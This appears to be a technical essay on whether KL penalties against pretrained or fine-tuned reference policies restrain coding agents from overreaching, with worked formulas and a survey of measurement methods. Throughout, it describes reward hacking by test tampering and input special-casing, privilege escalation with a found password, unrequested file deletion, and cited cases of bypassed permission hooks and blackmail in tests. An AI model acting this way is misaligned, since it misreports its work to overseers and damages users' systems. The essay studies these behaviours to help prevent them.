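# Do Pretrained and Supervised Reference Policies Encode Norms Against Overreaching Means?

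## What is a reference policy, and what would it mean for one to encode a norm?

A reference policy is a fixed language model that developers compare another model against while training it by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is anything that assigns probabilities to the actions available in a situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and some pieces of text are commands that a computer will run. Many developers reduce the trained model's reward as it drifts from the reference. This reduction, called the *KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty*, helps keep training stable and discourages the model from finding strange ways to score well.

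Language models now work as agents on people's computers, where they can do harm by going further than anyone asked, for example by rewriting the tests that check their work, using a password they came across, or deleting files. *Overreach* here means using methods that the person who set the task did not authorise, whether or not the task gets done. A penalty for diverging from the reference policy restrains overreach only if that policy seldom overreaches, which depends on how developers trained it.

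### From text prediction to a coding agent

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which developers adjust a model until it predicts well what comes next in documents from a vast body of text, including books, news, code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls a model that has only been pretrained a *base model*. Predicting text about people requires predicting what people do. In one of the paper's examples, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a model has to work out what a man in David's position would probably do, which may not be what he ought to do.

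Post-training is all the training that happens after pretraining. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate examples. For an agent, the examples are *trajectories*, which are full records of a run, including its messages, commands, outputs and edits. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

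Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, describe the whole sequence for a coding agent. They had two stronger models attempt thousands of software issues, several times each, discarded the runs that failed, and filtered the rest down to about 12,500 trajectories. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate those trajectories (SFT), followed by reinforcement learning. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, the model solved fewer than 10% before SFT, 57.8% after it, and 61.4% after reinforcement learning, so most of the gain came from imitation.

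The agent is a language model in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model writes the next command. Song and colleagues gave their agent a shell for running commands, a file editor and a way to submit the finished work.

### A failing function

Suppose a small billing library has a function, `split_bill`, that divides a sum among several people. For 10.00 and three people it returns 3.33 three times, a cent short, and a test that adds up the shares fails. The user asks the agent to fix the function. The reward is 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise. Real reward rules are similar. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward only if the agent's changes apply cleanly, the broken tests pass again and the other tests still pass.

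The honest fix gives the leftover cent to the first person. The tests pass and the reward is 1.

The agent could instead loosen the test so that 9.99 counts as 10.00. This is *test tampering*, which means changing the tests or the checking code so that incorrect work passes. An agent can also tamper without editing the test itself. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists changes to test configuration, timeouts and the selection of tests to run, and it records one agent that acknowledged a constraint on modifying tests but still wrote a new file into the test directory. Tampering earns the reward only if the final check uses the files the agent changed, so loosening the tolerance gains nothing if the scorer restores its own copy of the tests before running them. Restoring the tests would not stop a version of `split_bill` that returns the right shares for exactly 10.00 and three people and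 is wrong for everything else. The general term for getting the reward without doing the work is *reward hacking*. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists this special-casing of test inputs among its known forms, along with deleting tests and exiting early with a success status.

Now suppose the tests won't start on the agent's machine because a system package is missing, and the agent's account isn't allowed to install it. A deployment script in the project contains an administrator's password. The agent uses the password to install the package, which is privilege escalation, then runs the tests and writes the honest fix. The scorer's machine already has the package, so using the password raises the reward only indirectly, because an agent that can see test results corrects more of its mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models reports rare, similar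 cases in real use. While trying to finish the user's task, the model worked around broken permission hooks, the small programs that approve or block an agent's commands, and very rarely launched subagents with permission checks switched off.

Finally, the agent might fix the function properly but also make an *unrequested change*, such as deleting a file called `.env.old` that looked like clutter. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, built a scenario around such a file. When asked to tidy a directory, the coding agent Claude Code deleted everything in it, including the only copy of the credentials for a live system. They class this as a failure of authorisation rather than capability, since the agent completed the task.

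For `split_bill`, the tests never read `.env.old`, so the reward is 1 whether or not the model deletes it. Reinforcement learning can still strengthen the habit of deleting by accident. In the method that Liang and colleagues use, every action in an attempt shares that attempt's score, so a deletion becomes more probable after a successful run, along with the fix, and less probable after a failed one. If deletion is unrelated to success, these effects should roughly cancel over many runs. The reward then doesn't consistently encourage or discourage deletion, and much depends on the model's initial habits.

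### What the KL penalty charges for

The title of a 2024 paper by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, expresses the idea behind the penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the policy may improve its reward but is penalized for raising the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference policy.

Suppose two honest attempts at `split_bill` have failed, and the reference would now loosen the test once in 10,000 runs. If training rewards loosening the test, making it the model's usual response means raising its probability several thousand times over, which incurs a large penalty. If the reference would loosen the test one time in five, the penalty for making it the usual response is much smaller. The calculation doesn't refer to tests, passwords or permission, so the penalty would also apply to an ingenious honest fix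 that the reference would hardly ever write. A coefficient, β, scales the penalty. How rare an overreach must be under the reference for the penalty to prevent it depends on β and on how much reward the overreach brings.

Developers do not always use the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in domains such as mathematics. Song and colleagues removed it from their coding agent's training, while Liang and colleagues kept it in theirs. Without the penalty, nothing keeps the model close to its starting policy, but that policy still determines which actions the model tries and therefore which ones training can reinforce.

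### What counts as encoding a norm

A reference policy encodes a norm against an overreaching action if it gives that action low probability in situations where the action would be useful. This is a claim about behaviour, so it does not require the model to hold any belief or value. A belief or value would affect the KL penalty only by changing the model's probabilities.

The restriction to situations where overreaching would be useful is important. A model has no need to loosen a test when the bug is easy to fix, so an average over all tasks can look reassuring even when the model behaves badly on the hard ones. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in under 1% of runs across one large set of tasks but in every run of a single task from another set.

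The action also has to lack authorisation. If the user asks for a looser tolerance, the same edit to the same test file is part of the task. Qu and colleagues define an action as overeager if it falls outside what the prompt explicitly or implicitly authorises and either changes something or reads from a place marked as sensitive. A model that never edited a test file, whatever its instructions, would be a worse assistant and would not have learned the norm.

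A model's ability to state a rule is no evidence that it follows the rule. In one METR task, o3 was asked to write fast code but wrote code that fetched the correct answer from the scoring program's memory. When METR then asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. Newer models may behave better. OpenAI reports that on a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Stating a rule and following it are still different, though, and for a base model they involve predicting different documents. It can correctly predict an essay on good engineering, including warnings about test tampering, and still assign tampering a substantial probability in a log of a third failed attempt at `split_bill`.

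A low rate can also come from incompetence. A model that solves fewer than one issue in ten may never rewrite a test runner's configuration simply because it doesn't know how, and the rate could rise as training makes it more skilful. Models also attempt cheats they can't complete. METR found that many attempts at cheating failed, and in one programming-contest task the agent often wrote code to read answers that were not there. To measure the norm, an evaluator should therefore count attempts, including failed ones, in models that could have succeeded.

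A model may also hold back only because the prompt tells it to. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on pairs of scenarios that were identical except for a block of text stating what the user had consented to. The agent overreached in 0.0% of runs with the block and 17.1% without it. They interpret this as the agent matching its behaviour to the declaration rather than working out the limits for itself. This matters for the KL penalty because it compares the trained model and the reference on the same prompt. If the training tasks don't mention test files or passwords, the relevant behaviour is how the reference acts when nobody has mentioned them.

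### Which model serves as the reference

The reference is usually a frozen copy of the model from which reinforcement learning starts, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) says this copy is typically taken after SFT and before any reinforcement learning. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports runs that start directly from base models of the Qwen3 family. Some of these runs include a KL term, and their reference reflects pretraining alone. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests "reference resets", which replace the reference during training with the current policy, so the new reference has already gone through reinforcement learning. If the model had learned to loosen tests by then, the KL term would not penalize it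 for continuing to loosen them at the same rate.

Some papers obscure these differences by using "base model" for any model they have not yet modified, even one that has already been post-trained. Song and colleagues call their starting point an open-source base model, but they fine-tune Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and "Instruct" means that its developer has already post-trained it to follow instructions. Liang and colleagues use the term in the same way. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compares its models with an "unmodified base model" that is Llama 3.3 70b Instruct, and the "base models" of Qu and colleagues include Claude Sonnet 4.6, a finished commercial product. Restraint in an Instruct model may come from its developer's post-training, so it cannot count as evidence about which norms the model learned in pretraining.

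### Two expectations

One expectation is that a base model learns ordinary restraint from human text. Most people who fix a rounding error do not doctor the test. METR paid its human testers for high scores, which gave them a reason to cheat, but it knows of only one case among them of the kind of cheating it saw from models (though people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late). Marks and colleagues cite research on models' internal representations that offers some further support. In these representations, the assistant character sits close to helpful, professional human types, and much the same structure exists before post-training. On this view, a base model in the role of a software engineer should mostly act like a decent one.

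The opposing expectation starts from the rest of the corpus, which also includes hackers, shortcuts and much fiction about machines. Marks and colleagues themselves name HAL 9000 and the Terminator as bad role models that an AI assistant may draw on. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios. They concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of the relevant safety data was chat without tools, and in situations the training did not cover, the model fell back on its *pretraining prior*, the behaviour it predicts for a character in that situation based on pretraining text.

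Agent demonstrations may do little to fill such gaps. Song and colleagues filtered their trajectories by final result, length, valid formatting and difficulty. A run that repaired `split_bill` but also deleted `.env.old` would pass all of these filters. They also sensibly disabled the commands that could have let an agent look up the real solution in the project's history, so no trajectory can show an agent choosing not to use them.

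Cohen and colleagues argue that imitation carries a risk even if every demonstrator is scrupulous. In an unfamiliar situation, an ideal imitator has to give some probability to acts its demonstrators would never commit, because it has not seen enough to rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that probability. Their proof concerns an idealised learner, and they say that the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the failure exactly. Still, the argument makes it harder to base the first expectation on human decency alone. The disagreement is about whether a model that can edit the test file, and whose third repair of `split_bill` has just failed, would almost never edit the test or would do so often enough for reinforcement learning to amplify the behaviour.

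## How rare must overreach be in the reference for a KL penalty to contain it?

How rare overreach must be depends mostly on how often the reference policy succeeds honestly. If it often solves a task honestly and tampers with the tests once in a thousand runs, training with a KL penalty can keep tampering to a fraction of a percent of runs. If it almost never solves the task honestly, tampering that starts at the same rate can end up in most runs. Both results follow from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

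### The best policy under the penalty

Write P(τ) for the probability that the reference produces a trajectory τ, Q(τ) for the probability that the model in training produces it, and r(τ) for its reward. The KL divergence, KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(Q(τ)/P(τ)) over trajectories drawn from Q. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as Q comes to favour trajectories that P rarely produces. Training with the penalty tries to maximise

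average reward under Q − β × KL(Q‖P).

A single policy, B, achieves the maximum:

B(τ) = P(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β) / Z.

B gives each trajectory its probability under the reference, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by the constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy Q, the objective equals β ln Z − β × KL(Q‖B). The first term does not depend on Q, and the KL divergence is smallest when Q equals B, so the objective is highest there. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a belief update, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for whole agent trajectories. For agents, the formula is exact only if the computer responds to the same commands in the same way each time, because training can change the probabilities of the model's actions but not those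 of the computer's responses, such as whether a flaky test passes.

Dividing the formula for one trajectory by the formula for another removes Z and leaves an odds ratio:

B(τ₁)/B(τ₂) = P(τ₁)/P(τ₂) × exp((r(τ₁) − r(τ₂))/β).

So how often the best policy produces one trajectory rather than another depends only on their odds under the reference and the difference in their rewards.

### Tampering and honest success under a pass/fail reward

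In the `split_bill` example, an honest fix and a loosened test both earn a reward of 1. The difference in reward is zero, so the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of tampering to honest success stays the same as in the reference. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that changing β does not change this ratio. They were worried about good solutions that stay rare, but the same algebra applies to bad ones.

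In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) describes how the best policy approaches what he calls the filtered model as β shrinks. This model is the reference with its failing runs removed and the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Song and colleagues made much the same selection when they discarded failed demonstrations. The best policy's tampering rate should therefore approach the rate among the reference's *passing* runs.

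The other kinds of overreach fit the same formula. Deleting `.env.old` doesn't affect the reward, so if 3% of the reference's passing runs delete it, 3% of the best policy's passing runs do too. Using the administrator's password affects the reward indirectly. If runs that use it pass twice as often, the odds of using it roughly double when β is small.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference tampers in 0.1% of runs. A passing run then gains a factor of exp(10), about 22,026, over a failing one.

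Suppose the reference fixes the bug honestly in 40% of runs. Tampering then gets a weight of 0.001 × 22,026, or about 22, honest success gets about 8,811, and failure gets 0.6. Tampering makes up 0.25% of the total. Now suppose the bug is much harder and the reference fixes it honestly in only 0.01% of runs. Tampering still has a weight of 22, but honest success has 2.2 and failure has 1, so tampering makes up 87% of the total.

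Running the same calculation backwards gives the highest rate of tampering in the reference that would keep the best policy's rate at or below 1%.

| Honest success in the reference | Tampering at the optimum if the reference tampers in 0.1% of runs | Highest reference rate that keeps the optimum at or below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.25% | about 1 in 250 |
| 1% | 9% | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.01% | 87% | about 1 in 680,000 |
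| never | 96% | about 1 in 2.2 million |

All figures are for β = 0.1. The required rarity varies by a factor of almost 9,000 between the top and bottom rows, even though the reference's disposition toward tests is the same in both. The rate of overreach on each individual task therefore matters, especially on tasks the reference can't do.

A larger β helps on those tasks. At β = 0.2, the odds of a passing run rise by a factor of only 148, and on the impossible task the best policy tampers in 13% of runs rather than 96%. But the larger penalty also reduces the best policy's honest success, from about 90% to about 57% on the task that the reference solves 1% of the time.

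The effect of a given β also depends on the task. Dymetman calculates the β at which the best policy would pass 90% of the time. It is 0.23 if the reference passes 10% of the time, and 0.45 if the reference passes half the time. He suggests that developers choose a target pass rate and calculate β from it. This would make β easier to interpret, but passes obtained by tampering would still count toward the target.

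### The cost of an unlikely action

If the reference takes an action with probability p, a policy that always takes it and otherwise behaves like the reference has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats from the reference. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. For an action with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the divergence is 6.9 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is then 0.69, less than the reward of 1 that tampering brings when the alternative is certain failure. The penalty equals the reward at 10 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 22,026.

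An agent's run may contain hundreds of steps. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) states that the divergence between two policies' trajectories equals the average sum of their divergences at each step. A long run does not in itself protect against overreach. Once the model has opened the test file and begun to change the tolerance, the reference would probably finish the edit in much the same way, so the remaining steps add almost nothing to the penalty. Only steps that are unlikely under the reference add much, so the penalty is larger for an overreach that needs several of them. Two steps that the reference would each take once in a thousand times add 13.8 nats together, enough to outweigh the reward at β = 0.1.

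If the reference gave an action a probability of exactly zero, the KL penalty for taking it would be infinite, and no reward could offset it. Language models give every continuation some probability, however small, so the reference never provides this absolute protection in practice.

Replacing the reference during training weakens the penalty by an amount that can be calculated from the formula. Suppose training reaches the optimum, the developer makes the result the new reference, and training starts again. Each round multiplies the original probabilities by exp(reward/β) once more, so two rounds at β = 0.2 end where one round at β = 0.1 would have ended. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) periodically updates the reference when training image generators, because a fixed one slows learning. It also applies the penalty only to the samples whose reward looks least trustworthy, about 10%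 of each batch, which it identifies by comparing the reward with the scores of other reward models. This selective penalty would suit the `split_bill` problem well if a second scorer could recognise a tampered pass, but a single set of tests provides no other score for comparison.

### From the formula to a real training run

A developer can't take β from a published recipe and look up the answer in the table, because recipes average the training objective differently. *DeepSeek-V3.2* averages its objective, including the penalty, over each response's tokens (the small pieces of text that a model writes one at a time). *DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for models that use tools, averages over all the tokens in a group of responses. This choice changes how much a long response counts relative to a short one.

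Many recipes also rescale the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents a version of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) in which the model makes several attempts at each task, and training subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in sixteen passes, this increases the gap between passing and failing from 1 to about 4, which is equivalent to dividing β by four. The rescaling is strongest on tasks where passes are rare, which are also the tasks where the fewest honest attempts succeed alongside tampering.

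Even with the right β, a run need not reach the optimum. Training can reinforce only what the model tries, and an act with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 2% of groups of sixteen attempts. The model may also be unable to represent the optimal policy, as Dymetman describes. In his demonstration, a sequence of three symbols passes if the first and last match, and the model sees only the previous symbol when it chooses the next. An ideal policy would spread its probability over all nine passing sequences. The penalty was supposed to preserve the reference's variety, but training at a setting equivalent to β = 0.1 put 97% of the probability on one sequence, the same symbol three times, which the model could produce by copying.

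It isn't clear whether this makes tampering more or less likely. A run might collapse onto honest fixes and stop tampering. But an honest fix is different for every bug, while loosening a tolerance looks much the same everywhere, so tampering may be easier to learn. *ARMOR* (2026) explains failures in its own experiments along these lines. The penalty applies when a model writes outputs that are unlikely under the reference, but not when it stops writing outputs that are likely under it. A model can therefore narrow onto shortcut solutions with little penalty if the reference already produces them.

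An older experiment also suggests expecting only modest help from a KL penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) trained models on an imperfect reward and tracked their true quality with a separate "gold" score. The penalty made the model stop moving away from the starting policy sooner, but at any given KL distance the gold score was the same with or without it. The paper warns that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Runs like these, including the UK AI Security Institute's test of several β values, are better evidence of what happens in training than the formula is, though the formula is still useful for showing the direction of the incentive.

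### Why imitation leaves room for acts that nobody demonstrated

So far we have taken the reference's tampering rate as given. Cohen and colleagues consider the most favourable case, in which the reference imitates people who never overreach. They conclude that the rate would still be too high, for two reasons.

KL divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. Training an imitator keeps KL(demonstrator‖imitator) small, so the imitator rarely gives low probability to what the demonstrator does. This puts a much weaker limit on what the imitator does that the demonstrator wouldn't. Suppose that engineers never use a password they come across, and the imitator gives this a probability of 1 in 1,000. The divergence that training minimises is then only 0.001 nats, which is close to perfect. Reinforcement learning can then make password use routine with a divergence of 6.9 nats from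 the imitator. The resulting policy's divergence from the engineers is infinite, because they never use the password.

The second reason is that a careful imitator should not rule such acts out. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal learner that uses Solomonoff induction, which no real computer can run. The learner considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves and gives shorter programs more initial weight. Any such hypothesis can be extended with the clause "until event E happens; after that, do whatever earns the most reward." If E has never happened, the original and extended hypotheses have made the same predictions, so past data cannot favour either one. The extended hypothesis has less weight only because it is longer. If the clause takes 20 bits to write, the learner must give the switch to reward-seeking a probability of about one in a million, and a policy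 that makes the switch has a KL divergence of about 14 nats from the learner.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that, once an unprecedented event has occurred, some policy earns close to the maximum reward while its divergence from the imitator is at most roughly the length of the shortest program that describes the event, the reward and a target score. This bound doesn't depend on how long the policy then runs or how scrupulous the demonstrators were. More demonstrations help only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find. They prove that this improvement is extremely slow, because the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

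The argument holds only if near-maximal reward is bad. That may not be true for `split_bill`, because an honest fix earns the full reward. It is true for a task with no honest solution, which is also where the figures in the table above are worst.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether any of this happens with a real model, using the pretrained version of Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral simulated a student, and a second policy, built on Mixtral and trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher. A separate model scored the positivity of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. The reference was Mixtral itself.

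They first tried the usual penalty with a fixed coefficient but had trouble setting the coefficient. Either the model found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the model never learned anything. So they built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget over the whole conversation, and ran it with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, and the scoring model rated an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. The teacher used much of its 20 nats in the first few turns to establish the pattern of silence. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty turns into the conversation. With 10 nats, it did the same less reliably. When GPT-3.5-turbo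 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time.

A KL budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the reference does once in 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would answer a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. If they are right, the trained teacher stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but moved more than 10 nats away from the people the imitator copied.

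That comparison rests on a guess about people, and Mixtral's pretraining text was not a clean record of trusted teachers. Web text contains blank and broken transcripts, so some of the probability that Mixtral gives to silence may be accurate imitation of messy data rather than an imitator's uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also leaves one step of the theory untested. The theory predicts that high-reward policies are simple *because* they seek reward, whereas silence is simple anyway and happened to score well. The experiment does show that a short departure that adds little to the KL penalty can redirect everything that follows. This makes a per-token penalty misleading, and they advise developers to watch the total divergence over an episode instead.

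Agents can behave in ways comparable to silence. For example, once a log shows that an agent has loosened one test, a good language model should predict that it will loosen the next.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a *pessimistic* imitator as the reference instead. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of its hypotheses, so an act gets some probability even if only one low-weight hypothesis gives it any. The pessimistic imitator keeps only the reasonably plausible hypotheses and gives each act the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Because the hypotheses assign different probabilities, these minimums add up to less than 1. The remainder is the probability that the imitator requests help from a human.

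After the third failed repair of `split_bill`, some plausible hypotheses might predict that an engineer would loosen the test, and others that the engineer would refuse. The lowest probability that any of them gives to loosening the test is then zero or close to it. This effectively rules out loosening it, and the agent asks.

If the true demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never gives an act more probability than the demonstrator would. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the demonstrator, and it gives zero probability to any act the demonstrator would never commit. By keeping more hypotheses, the developer can make it as likely as desired that the demonstrator is among them, but the imitator will then request help more often. These requests become rarer over time, because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite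 sum even over an infinite run.

Nobody knows how to build this imitator at a useful scale. A group of separately trained models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, because it could miss an important hypothesis. The method also needs people available to answer, and it would hold back an agent whose best ideas are ones no human would have had. This restriction would matter more for a system meant to find new mathematics than for a coding agent, for which asking before touching a test file seems a small burden.

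### Unlikely actions and large consequences

The KL penalty depends on how unusual an action is, not on how large its effects are. Deleting the only copy of a set of credentials gets the same penalty as choosing an equally improbable variable name. A policy can therefore stay very close to the reference in its action probabilities and still produce very different outcomes.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, respond by penalising differences from the reference in the situations a policy reaches as well as in the actions it takes. Their measure compares how often each policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there. They also replace KL divergence with χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which rises much faster for events that are rare under the reference. If a policy always reaches a state that the reference reaches once in 10,000 runs, its KL divergence is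 about 9.2 and its χ² divergence is 9,999.

They prove that such a penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in the *true* reward if the measured and true rewards are correlated in the reference's behaviour. A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. In tests that included traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, penalties on the states reached gave better true performance than penalties on action probabilities. The action-probability penalties were also hard to tune in some settings.

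Whether the correlation condition holds depends on the row of the table. Where the reference fixes 40% of bugs honestly and tampers in 0.1% of runs, a passing test is good evidence of correct code. In the 0.01% row, tampering outnumbers honest fixes ten to one, so most passes are false and the reward is a poor proxy before training begins, whichever divergence the penalty uses. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) correct the reward instead, for problems where no good reference exists. They ask people to compare the trained policy's behaviour with the reference's, and learn from the answers which behaviour the original reward overvalued.

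### Which training recipes still use the penalty

This analysis matters only if developers use the penalty, and published practice is divided. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* presents GRPO with a KL term as the dominant baseline for training agents. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, removes the term to allow less restricted updates. It calls this "common practice" and reports that it caused neither instability nor over-optimisation. *DeepTool* includes the term in its formula but sets the coefficient to 0.0. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a training recipe for science and mathematics problems, dropped the term because the reference model would not fit in memory alongside the model being trained.

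Developers who keep the term mostly discuss stability and accuracy. *PrAg-PO* (2026) tried a coefficient of 0.04 in mathematical training and found that it delayed the collapse of training but lowered accuracy, because it kept the model too close to its starting point. A coefficient of 0.04 is already weak compared with the one in the worked example. Ignoring differences in normalisation, a reward of 1 then offsets 25 nats, enough to make certain an act that the reference commits once in 72 billion runs. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.001 in one of its language-model experiments, so a reward of 1 offsets 1,000 nats, whereas Cohen and colleagues' teacher needed only 20. On a task that the model can't solve honestly, penalties this weak put almost no limit on tampering if it ever occurs during training.

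Some KL terms measure distance from something other than the original reference. For its small models trained from scratch, *Target Policy Optimization* penalises distance from the recent version of the model that generated the current batch of attempts. Removing this penalty made training collapse when rewards were sparse, but the penalty only keeps the model close to its own recent behaviour. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) proves that ordinary reinforcement learning limits the drift in each step even when β is zero, though many small steps can still add up to a large drift.

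*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialist models by reinforcement learning in separate domains, then training a final model to match more than ten of them. This second stage minimises the final model's KL divergence from each specialist on text the final model writes. The objective looks like a KL penalty without a reward, with these specialists as the references. If the coding specialist had learned to loosen tests, this stage would teach the final model to do the same.

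Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024, and again in the 2025 published version, that a KL penalty ties all cutting-edge language models to a purely predictive base policy. The recipes above don't fit that description. Several have no penalty, and the last stage of *DeepSeek-V4* measures drift from models that reinforcement learning has already changed. These recipes come from open-model developers and academic groups, so they don't show what the closed laboratories do. Without a penalty, the thresholds in the table no longer apply, and the starting policy matters only through its influence on what the model tries.

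## How can the probability of a rare overreaching action be measured?

The simplest way to measure how often a model overreaches is to run it many times and count. This works for common behaviour but takes a very large number of runs at the rates that matter for a KL penalty. In the worked example above, the reference solved the task honestly in 0.01% of runs, and the penalty could contain tampering only if it occurred in fewer than about 1 in 680,000 runs.

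### What a clean evaluation rules out

If a model tampers with probability p on each run, n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if an evaluator sees no tampering in n runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming that an operation is safe because it has not yet gone wrong.

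After 3,000 clean runs, the rate could still be 0.1%, about 680 times too high for that task. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 680,000 would take about two million clean runs of that task.

If the true rate of tampering were 0.00001, there would be a 97% chance of seeing none in 3,000 runs. But a million training runs would contain about ten cases, which reinforcement learning could reward.

Estimating a rate takes more runs than setting an upper bound on it. An estimate with an error of about 10% requires roughly 100 observed events. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that means about ten million runs, as *SCARCE* (2026) calculates. For a rate of one in a billion, it means about 100 billion runs, according to Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that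 when the count is almost always zero, it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

The probability of overreaching may be easier to measure in base models than in finished products. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) notes that undesirable outputs are often common in freshly trained models and that post-training makes them rare. But a developer who wants the ratio of tampering to honest success also has to measure honest success, which is itself rare on the hardest tasks.

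The rule of three also covers only the prompts that the evaluator used. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of them produced at least one. For one request, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% for the worst of 25 small, innocent rewordings. These were chat answers rather than agents' actions, but they are a reason not to assume that a rate measured on one description of the `split_bill` bug holds for another.

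### Why one example of cheating is not enough

A language model assigns an exact probability to any text, so an evaluator could write out one example of tampering and read off its probability without thousands of runs. The result would usually be far below the probability of tampering, because many different texts amount to the same act. For example, the agent could loosen the `split_bill` test in many versions that differ only in the tolerance, the rounding rule or the comment beside the change. If there were 100,000 such versions, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million, the act's probability would be 0.1%.

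Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. The probability of the act is then a sum over everything the model might write first:

P(act) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(act | reasoning).

Placing an example directly after the task leaves out this reasoning, so the example's probability applies to a situation the model may hardly ever be in.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, acknowledge the first problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, but they still use the probability of a fixed output for much of their work because it takes little compute and lets them compare prompts. They calculate it for each prompt in a small test set, fit a curve to the ten highest values, and extrapolate to estimate the highest value in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten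 of the true risk. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers and checked each for a key term, and the forecasts remained accurate.

A developer could use the same method on 900 training tasks to forecast how likely overreach is on the worst of 90,000. This would help because a few hard tasks may account for most of the tampering. The method assumes that the tested tasks are a fair sample of the rest, and it needs a reasonable estimate of the probability on each tested task.

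### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* estimates how often one model does something by running a different model that does it more often. The second model is the *proposal*. Write p(y) for the probability of a run y under the reference and q(y) for its probability under the proposal, and let E(y) be 1 if the run contains the act and 0 if it doesn't. The evaluator draws m runs from the proposal and calculates

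estimated rate = (1/m) × Σ E(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ).

The ratio p/q corrects for the proposal overreaching more often than the reference. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal gives some probability to every overreaching run that the reference could produce.

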